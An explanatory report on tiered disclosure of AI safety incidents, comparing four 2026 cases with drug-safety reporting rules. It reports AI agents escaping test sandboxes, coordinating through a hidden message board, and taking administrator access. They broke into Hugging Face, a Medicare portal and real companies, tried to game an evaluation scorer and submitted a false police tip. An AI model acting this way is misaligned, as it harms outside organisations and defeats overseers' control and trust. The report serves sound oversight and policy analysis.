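# Tiered disclosure of AI safety incidents to staff, boards, regulators and the public

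## What counts as an AI safety incident and what tiered disclosure means

Tiered disclosure is a rule, set in advance, under which different audiences receive different facts about the same incident at different times. Drug regulators, aviation authorities and stock-market regulators have worked with such rules for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also have to decide whom to tell what, and when, about their own accidents. When one of their models does something dangerous, the people with some claim to know include the company's staff and board, government regulators, whoever owns a system the model touched, other developers running similar tests, and the public. These people need different facts, some of which are dangerous to disclose.

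The problem became urgent in 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said their models escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations.

### Incident, near miss, hazard and vulnerability

In this report, a safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set to prevent harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and each law sets its own threshold for what counts.

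Suppose a developer is testing how well an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and take many steps on its own) finds security holes. Engineers put the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, with a practice copy of a company's server, and instruct it to attack only the copy. But one engineer has misconfigured the gateway between the sandbox and the internet. The agent finds the gap, reaches a real firm's server and copies customer records.

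The misconfigured gateway is a vulnerability, a flaw that a person or an agent could exploit. Models also have vulnerabilities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data as examples. "Hazard" is a broader term for any condition or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. It covers the open gateway, and it would also cover a tendency in the agent to improvise whenever a task stalls.

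A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. Suppose a monitoring program had stopped the run while the agent was still trying the gateway. No records would have been sent, but the developer would have learned that the gateway was open and that the agent would use it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the usual reason for collecting near misses, which is that they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

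Sources disagree on whether a near miss is an "incident". Wei and Heim count it as one. In their sequence, a hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment, and then produces an incident, which is either a near miss or a "harm event". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and classes near misses as "AI hazards". Two agencies using different definitions could therefore publish very different incident counts for the same events.

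The choice of definition affects disclosure because reporting duties usually depend on what counts as an "incident". The Frontier Model Forum argues that many near misses should be shared through voluntary channels rather than formal reports, because overly broad reporting triggers would overwhelm regulators with weak signals and make companies warier of sharing early warnings. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would have to file the reports, and voluntary channels contain only what companies choose to share.

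### When the AI system is the source

A newer term, "control incident", overlaps with these terms but doesn't match any one of them. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.) In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The agencies separately define a control near miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

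An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a stranger had planted text on a web page telling the agent to open the gateway (prompt injection), the agencies would class the resulting action as instructed and look elsewhere for the primary cause. The engineer's mistake with the gateway does not rule out a control incident, because one of the agencies' examples of such an incident is an AI exploiting a misconfiguration that a human introduced.

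The agencies compare control incidents with the older category of cybersecurity incidents, which US law defines as occurrences that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violate security law or policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into a firm's server causes both. An agent that makes a payment or moves a robot arm without permission may cause only a control incident, and a thief who steals a developer's files with a stolen password causes only a cybersecurity incident. The two categories probably overlap more than they appear to in these examples, because the legal definition also covers violations of security policy, so an agent that merely bypasses a gateway has arguably already caused a cybersecurity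 incident.

Official definitions of an incident still differ. NSA (2026), announcing the joint guidance, described control incidents as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That description is narrower than the guidance itself, and its three examples (unsanctioned network activity, data exfiltration and system compromise) all concern computers and networks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a meeting notice, uses "SI incident" for a much broader class that includes attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction. The joint guidance leaves a common severity scale to future work, so each developer decides for itself which uninstructed actions are "significant".

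Applied to the sandbox case, the vocabularies give these labels:

| Stage of the case | Wei and Heim | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway is open, no agent is running | Hazard | AI hazard | No label of its own |
| The agent starts work behind the open gateway | Situation | AI hazard | Arguably a control near miss |
| A monitor stops the agent as it tries the gateway | Near miss | AI hazard | Control near miss |
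| The agent reaches the internet but harms nobody | Near miss | AI hazard | Control incident |
| The agent copies the firm's customer records | Harm event | AI incident | Control incident and cybersecurity incident |

The fourth row matters most for disclosure. The agent has escaped, but under a harm-based definition nothing reportable has happened, and there is no victim to complain or call a journalist. Unless a rule requires the developer to tell someone, the few employees who read the logs can remain the only people who know.

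### The five settings of a disclosure rule

A rule for telling people about incidents has to settle five matters: audience, content, timing, duty, and permission to pass the facts on.

Audience is who receives the facts. The October guidance separates three audiences, with one practice each for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. Content is which facts they receive, including whether names appear. Choices about content include de-identification, which means removing details that would show who reported an event or which organisation it concerns. Timing is how soon the facts arrive. A rule that sets a deadline needs a reporting clock, which is the time allowed between a defined starting event, such as discovery, and the report.

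Duty is whether the developer is required to disclose or may choose to. The Frontier Model Forum bases much of its vocabulary on this distinction. It uses "incident reporting" for notifying an authority after a defined event, which is usually required by law and usually one-way. It uses "information sharing" for a continuing exchange in which all participants both give and receive information.

Recipients' permission to use and share information is easily forgotten, but it can matter as much as the speed of disclosure. If the firm in the sandbox case may not tell its own customers, they remain uninformed however quickly the developer acted. The guidance itself is marked TLP:CLEAR under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme, which means recipients may share the document without restriction. The agreement that the Forum's member companies signed in March 2025 is stricter and limits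 recipients to listed safety and security uses, such as improving safeguards or detecting threats.

The settings vary independently. A contract might require the developer to tell the firm within a day exactly which records the agent copied, and the developer might leave the firm free to inform its customers. A week later, the developer might voluntarily tell other developers about the gateway setting, without naming the firm and under an embargo. They would agree to keep the information secret until everyone had checked their own gateways.

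Tiered and selective disclosure can look the same from outside on any given day, but under selective disclosure the holder of the facts decides case by case what to release and to whom, with no prior rule. A fair test is whether someone who had read the rule beforehand could have predicted what they would be told. A written policy that promises each audience facts "where appropriate" fails that test, even if it is called tiered disclosure.

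Delay affects only when people are told. Most tiered systems include some delay, but a company that tells everyone everything six months late has delayed disclosure without tiering it. Leaking is passing on facts without permission, and those facts may be accurate. Full publication gives every audience the same facts at the same time, so it has no tiers.

### Three intervals

How long a developer took to disclose an incident depends on which of three periods is measured. The first runs from the event to its detection. The second runs from detection to notice, when the developer tells those affected or the authorities. The third runs from notice to publication.

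The dates in this version of the sandbox case are invented. The agent leaves the sandbox on 3 March, and an employee reading old logs finds out on 12 May, 70 days later. The developer tells the firm and a regulator on 14 May and publishes an account on 2 November, 172 days after that. The developer can truthfully announce that it notified the firm within 48 hours of discovery, but its software had held the firm's customer records for 72 days before anyone told the firm. An engineer at another company with the same faulty gateway, who learns of the problem from the published account, does so 244 days after the agent left.

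A delay in each interval suggests a different failing. A long wait before detection suggests weak monitoring, and if nobody ever notices the event, the wait never ends. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. A long wait between detection and notice suggests indecision, delay by lawyers or concealment, though it can also mean that staff were still working out whose server the agent had entered. A long wait before publication may mean that an embargo is working as intended, or that the company hopes interest will fade. Critics often treat the intervals as one. The Philadelphia police, for example, objected to a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting a false tip from an Anthropic model, but by Hoefer's dates, nearly all of that time passed before detection.

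It can also be unclear when the notification period starts. Suppose an automatic alert about the gateway fired on 4 March and nobody read it until 12 May. The developer took 71 days to notify the firm if detection means the alert firing, but only two if it means a person understanding the alert. Starting the clock only when a person understands the alert also gives a company little reason to read its alerts quickly. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents "immediately", but that requirement is unclear unless the starting point is defined.

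Shorter deadlines are not always better, either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume the causes have already been fully analyzed will produce premature and unreliable reports. This is a strong objection to requiring full explanations within days, but a much weaker one to requiring a short early notice reporting that an agent escaped and which systems it reached.

### What each wider audience adds and costs

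Telling more people about an incident brings in those who can catch mistakes and those who hold missing facts. The developer can see from its logs what the agent sent, but only the firm can say what the copied records contained, so the agencies advise developers to set up channels for reports from outsiders. A study of wildlife collisions with aircraft, cited by Wei and Heim, gives a rough idea of the gain. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US regulator's database and added information to another 7% that had come from other sources. Telling other developers lets them learn from the incident, and telling the public lets people with no stake in the company judge its account.

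This widening also creates legal exposure. Hoefer points out that a company that reports candidly discloses what failed, when it found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want those details. Wei and Heim conclude from nine safety-critical industries that reporting systems can serve learning or accountability but rarely both, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose reports would be most useful for learning. They suggest that a country may need separate systems to achieve both.

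Disclosure can also cause alarm, but this is a weaker reason for silence than companies may suppose, because silence leaves public speculation in place. *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues* (Hale, 2026) describes guidance from CISA, the FBI and foreign partners on outages of computer services, which can cause panic even before speculation adds to it. The agencies recommend clear, timely and accurate messages that are fitted to each audience and compatible with containment and police work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) lists keeping credibility among the reasons to communicate. Neither text is about AI, and an AI agent that broke out of a laboratory may frighten people more than a failed payment system does.

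An incident report detailed enough to help another developer fix its gateway may also help an attacker get through one that hasn't been fixed.

Tiers ease this conflict only to the extent that the facts can be separated. The firm needs the list of copied records and has little use for the commands the agent typed, while another developer needs the gateway setting but not the firm's name. Sometimes the same fact would help one reader prevent a similar incident and another cause one, and then somebody has to decide who must wait to receive it.

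## Who was told what, and when, in four AI incidents of 2026

Beyond what the law required, developers in 2026 mostly decided case by case who would have to wait to be told about an incident. For four incidents, enough dates are public to reconstruct who knew what at each point. In all four, agents that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic was training or testing acted on the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

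### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It ran them in sandboxes that were meant to keep them off the internet.

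OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of what came first. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosts for its research. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the store, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI cut off the agents' access. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw, and on 7 July it restarted its cybersecurity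 tests. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But according to its own chronology, one team had seen the board in late May and responders had identified it on 27 June. By 6 July an outside supplier knew about one of the flaws the agents had used, while OpenAI's incident leaders still did not know what the agents had been doing with the store. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

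### Two days from alert to publication

Hugging Face was the first to go public, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. OpenAI began a new investigation on 19 July after an alert about odd activity in its research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI (2026) published a first account the next day and called its findings preliminary.

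This was the fastest notice of the four cases, but OpenAI had less choice about giving it than the timing suggests. The public already knew about the break-in, and Hugging Face's investigators had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could probably have hidden its involvement only briefly. OpenAI's account of its initial response lists contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, but mentions no government body.

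### What OpenAI added between July and August

OpenAI updated its post on 28 and 29 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and published its technical report and a summary on 26 August. The account changed in four ways.

One was the identity of the main model. On 21 July OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said that the second model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with that statement but shows how narrow it was. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that this model and Astra had different post-training,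 the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

OpenAI's account of when the activity began also changed. In its first post, in July, it described an accident during one evaluation. It first mentioned the message board in the Black Hat talk, where staff also traced the activity back to May. Some of that gap is innocent, because OpenAI was still piecing events together. But its responders had dealt with the 5 July compromise 16 days before the first post, and readers could not have learned from that post that there had been any earlier trouble.

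The list of affected outsiders also grew. The first post named only Hugging Face. On 28 July OpenAI added four accounts on four other services, along with "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". In August it named Modal, a cloud company where a customer's application had been taken over, and referred to another platform only as "Organization 1". It also disclosed that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack.

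The fourth change concerned the agents' aim. OpenAI said in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. The outside investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheated answers as genuine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on the same day as the investigators' findings, still treats looking up solutions as a primary motive, although it also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer. The difference affects how serious the risk appears, because an agent that tries to deceive its evaluators is more worrying than one that looks up the answers.

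### The terms of the outside investigation

Those investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was also published on 26 August and describes the terms in unusual detail.

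The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was planned for two days, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and 15 and 16 August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. Their collection of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

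OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript dated from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

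METR could describe the general terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty and withheld some quantities. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the analysis, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. METR also admits it worried that its findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and says this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

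The investigators' findings are good evidence of the agents' conduct. The investigators read raw reasoning that OpenAI had no obligation to show them, and they contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive. But they did not cover May or examine how alerts were handled, so their findings provide almost no evidence about disclosure. OpenAI's word is the only source for who inside the company knew about the message board and when.

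Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, a review for Fortune, found that OpenAI's report clearly omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Forlini also found the report less technical than the post-mortem Hugging Face had released on 29 July, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report contained no code and little of what the agents had written to one another, although the summary OpenAI posted that day quotes several messages. Leaving out code is easy to defend when other companies may have the same flaws, but leaving out the prompt is harder to excuse because readers need it to judge how far the agents departed from their instructions. METR's seven questions did at least cover the prompts.

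### A month's wait and a general inbox in Australia

OpenAI wrote in its 28 July update that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. About two weeks later, it needed to notify another owner.

An OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending had broken into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and had retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Detection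 therefore took at most 54 days, and at least 29 more passed before OpenAI told the agency. (The commonly reported total of 84 days counts from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, to 10 September, the date in Australia. On a single calendar it is 83.)

OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Services Australia staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 35 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on 14 September, the agency's security team began testing whether the flaw was real. On 15 September it confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services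 Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about the breach publicly on 24 September.

Australia was thus responsible for some of the delay after 10 September, but OpenAI's choice of address made that delay likely. Richard Marles, as acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the matter. With that level of access, OpenAI could have contacted the government by telephone.

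OpenAI apologised in late September in a post titled "How we will do better for Australia". According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full account, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the inbox or match the company's recent practice. In July, OpenAI had published preliminary findings about the Hugging Face break-in a day after connecting its agents to it. The email OpenAI eventually sent to Australia was five paragraphs long. A shorter one in August, naming the affected page, would have let the agency start repairs almost a month earlier.

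The agency and the public also received different facts. OpenAI's email said the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Its public account, as of 24 September, covered only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) described this as an allegation that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate, although Services Australia had held OpenAI's own statement about the test file for two weeks. Both sides said they had no evidence that the agent had accessed personal records.

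The Australian government, like OpenAI, had an interest in the timing. In the tabled messages, its staff worry that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready.

### Google, Irregular and The Wall Street Journal

In Google's case, an outside security firm, Irregular, knew about the incident before Google did. In May, during a test run by Irregular, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies. The exercise called for the model to retrieve information from a fictional company (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). But the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally given the model internet access. The model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems.

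Irregular told Axios that it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, seven or eight weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had approached it. A Chinese summary of the Journal's story, 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), reports that Irregular told Google in May, which would double the wait. Irregular's own statement is closer to the source, so late July is the better date. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the three companies, but Sabin's Axios article gives no date for that contact, so how long Google took to contact them is unknown.

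Google said nothing in public because it did not regard the episode as "misalignment", meaning a model acting against what people intend. It called the episode "mistaken identity", and Adkins said that "the model acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which relays an article in The Verge. If public disclosure exists only to warn of models that defy their instructions, a model that stops on finding its mistake adds little to the record. But this criterion covers only the model's behaviour. A company whose systems an AI has entered needs to know about it whatever the AI believed at the time, and another developer using the same laboratory needs to know that its tests can reach the internet. Google also compared Gemini's behaviour to that of ethical hackers who find flaws through bug-bounty programmes,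 but those hackers are invited and report what they find to the company concerned.

Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, took a broader view, telling the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it has not caused harm or revealed a wider pattern. Under Google's criterion, the public would have learned nothing, and in practice a newspaper determined when the information became public.

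Irregular has since said that the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from the same issue. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four companies announced them separately over seven weeks, with Google last. The staggered announcements hid the common cause. Readers who followed them one at a time saw what looked like independent breakouts, when much of the cause lay in one supplier's test environment. Constantin argues that the story is therefore about supplier management rather than model capability. That goes a little far, since the models did break into real systems once the connection was open. Irregular gave the developers the relevant warning in July, well before the public could connect the cases.

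### Anthropic's false tip and visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of these occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip suggesting it had seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden filling in forms. The police said the tip went to spam and nobody passed it on for investigation.

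They nonetheless called the delay "unacceptable", which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) presented as criticism of Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. But Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. Anthropic therefore detected it after 18 September, and the police knew by 9 October, the day of publication, so notice and publication both came within three weeks of detection. Of the 83 days between the tip and the report, at least 62 passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. Closer monitoring of the tests could have saved nearly all of the 83 days, while a quicker decision to notify could have saved three weeks at most.

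Claude models also sent 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through a US State Department website during tests, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when Anthropic discovered them. The 19 later applications suggest that nobody had noticed the first, or at least that nobody had acted on it. Without firm dates for when Anthropic discovered the applications and when it told the department, neither delay can be measured.

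Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This is a sensible way to address slow detection, but it would not have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal and Services Australia did not.

### The intervals compared

The Medicare dates below are in Australian time, and the Hugging Face intervals are counted from 11 July, the first day of the break-in. A range or limit appears where only a month or an outer bound is known.

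| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Google and three companies | Anthropic and the false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | May | 18 July |
| Detection by the developer | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | By 12 August | Late July, through Irregular | After 18 September |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | Not established | By 9 October |
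| Notice to authorities | Not established | 10 September to the affected agency, which told the Signals Directorate on 15 September | Not established | By 9 October, to the police as the affected party |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September | 18 September | 9 October |
| Event to detection | 8–9 days | At most 54 days | 7–13 weeks | At least 62 days |
| Detection to notice | 0–1 day | At least 29 days | Not established | At most 21 days |
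| Notice to publication | 1 day | 14 days | Not established (7–8 weeks from detection) | At most 21 days |

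## How drug safety rules grade reports by seriousness

When a drug company learns that its product may have harmed a patient, regulations set whom it must tell and within how many days. OpenAI, by contrast, could decide for itself when to write to Services Australia about the Medicare portal. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, requires sorting reports because people who take any common drug will also have heart attacks, broken hips and headaches, mostly for unrelated reasons. If companies reported every such event to everyone at once, the few that matter would be hard to find.

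### One suspected reaction in a trial

Suppose a company is testing a new arthritis drug, and a participant is hospitalized with liver failure. The US rule is section 312.32 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, published online as eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. (An IND, or investigational new drug application, is what a company files before testing an unapproved drug on people.) The company running the trial, known as the sponsor, applies three tests.

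An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. An event can also count if, in a doctor's judgement, it endangers the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. A severe headache that passes by evening is not serious in this sense, but liver failure that puts the patient in hospital is. Either the sponsor or the investigator (the doctor running the trial at that site) can judge an event serious, so the sponsor cannot downgrade an event that the investigator considers serious.

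The test of expectedness compares the event with the investigator brochure, which summarizes for trial doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug. An event is unexpected if the brochure omits it or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, liver failure is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, or if it mentions liver failure only as a side effect of similar drugs.

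For causation, the sponsor needs evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event, but not proof. A single case is enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, and the regulation gives liver injury as an example. One or more cases may also be enough if the event, such as a ruptured tendon, has no usual link to drugs but is rare among the kind of people in the trial. Some older participants would have heart attacks even without the drug, so the sponsor has to check across the whole trial whether heart attacks are more frequent in the group taking it.

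The liver failure passes all three tests. Suppose the sponsor hears of it on 3 March and concludes on 6 March that it qualifies. The sponsor must then tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and every investigator using the drug by 21 March, 15 calendar days after reaching that conclusion. If the patient was at immediate risk of death, the sponsor must also notify the FDA by 10 March, seven days after first hearing of the case. A slow assessment pushes back the 15-day deadline, and the sponsor's duty to review safety information "promptly" is the main limit on such delay. The seven-day deadline leaves much less room for delay because it runs from when the sponsor first hears of the case.

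Each report must also list the sponsor's earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them. The sponsor sends further findings as they become available, so it can report a suspicion first and explain it later. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor can still deny it. This protection is modest, because people can still sue over the reaction itself.

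The sponsor must also file a 15-day report if an expected serious reaction, one the brochure already lists, becomes markedly more frequent. The same rule applies to findings from animal tests or other studies that suggest a significant risk to people.

Even with these filters, sponsors have reported too many events. FDA's final guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (December 2025), includes recommendations on analysing events across a whole body of data. RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary by a quality-assurance association, describes the aim as reducing "over-reporting" of events that reflect no real change in risk.

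### After approval

Once a drug is on sale, most reports come from ordinary medical practice, where there is no control group. The US rule for this stage, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, therefore drops the causation test for most reports. The company must report every serious and unexpected event to FDA within 15 calendar days of first learning of it, even if no one thinks the drug caused it. Events in a formal study after approval must be reported only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. The drug's public label replaces the brochure as the baseline for what is expected.

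All other events go into periodic reports, which also review the 15-day alerts from the same period and list any action taken, such as a label change. FDA can withdraw approval of a drug if the company fails to keep records or file reports.

The European Union relies less on whether a reaction was expected. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, companies have 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, including one already on the label, and 90 days to report non-serious reactions that occur in the EU. European regulators therefore receive many quick reports of known harms, but a company cannot delay a report by arguing that the label already lists the reaction.

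| Report | Time allowed | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial: unexpected, suspected, and fatal or life-threatening | 7 days | Sponsor first receives the information | FDA |
| US trial: serious, unexpected and suspected | 15 days | Sponsor decides that the event qualifies | FDA and all participating investigators |
| US after approval: serious and unexpected | 15 days | Company first receives the information | FDA |
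| US after approval: all other events | 30 days for quarterly reports, 60 days for annual ones | End of each quarter for three years, then each anniversary of approval | FDA |
| EU after approval: serious | 15 days | Company learns of the reaction | EudraVigilance, the EU database |
| EU after approval: non-serious, within the EU | 90 days | Company learns of the reaction | EudraVigilance |

### The committee that knows more than the company

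In many trials, neither the participants nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. This blinding keeps expectations from distorting the results, but it can also keep the people running the trial from seeing a danger, such as heart attacks accumulating in one group. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside clinicians and at least one statistician who review the results by treatment group during the trial. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that this committee is often the only group to see such results.

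The sponsor often appoints and pays the committee's members, but FDA recommends that they have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. Meetings often have two parts. Company staff, investigators and regulators can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment that reveal nothing about the drug's effects. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the figures attend the closed session. Afterwards the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, giving it only the data it needs to decide. Most often the committee recommends no change.

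Ethics committees, which judge whether a trial remains acceptable, generally see only blinded data. Some sponsors also use a separate safety team, which may learn which treatment a patient with a serious reaction received but should not see evidence of whether the drug works. Each group's access depends on what it has to decide, and the company that owns the drug knows less than the committee it set up.

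OpenAI's outside investigators were in the opposite position, since they had to ask the company for data it already held. Medical researchers withhold data from a sponsor to avoid biasing an experiment, a reason that mostly does not apply to an AI developer investigating its own accident. But FDA also recommends that a written charter settle the committee's questions, data and procedures before it sees any results, and that practice could carry over. FDA's regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent.

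### EudraVigilance's access groups

EudraVigilance has unusually explicit tiers of access. Its access policy, which the European Medicines Agency (2025) revised in April 2025, divides each case report into 272 data elements, such as the patient's age or the dose, and lists the elements that each of seven groups may see. The European Economic Area (EEA) in the table is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

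| Group | Elements available | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EEA medicines regulators, the European Commission and the Agency | 272 | Authorised staff |
| Health professionals and the public | 53 | Spontaneous reports only; no permission needed |
| Companies with a medicine on the market | 228 | Case narratives on formal request; all 272 elements for reports they sent in themselves |
| Academic researchers | 228 | EEA institutions, after a research request and a signed confidentiality undertaking |
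| World Health Organization's monitoring centre | 134 | Reports from within the EEA, under a data-sharing arrangement |
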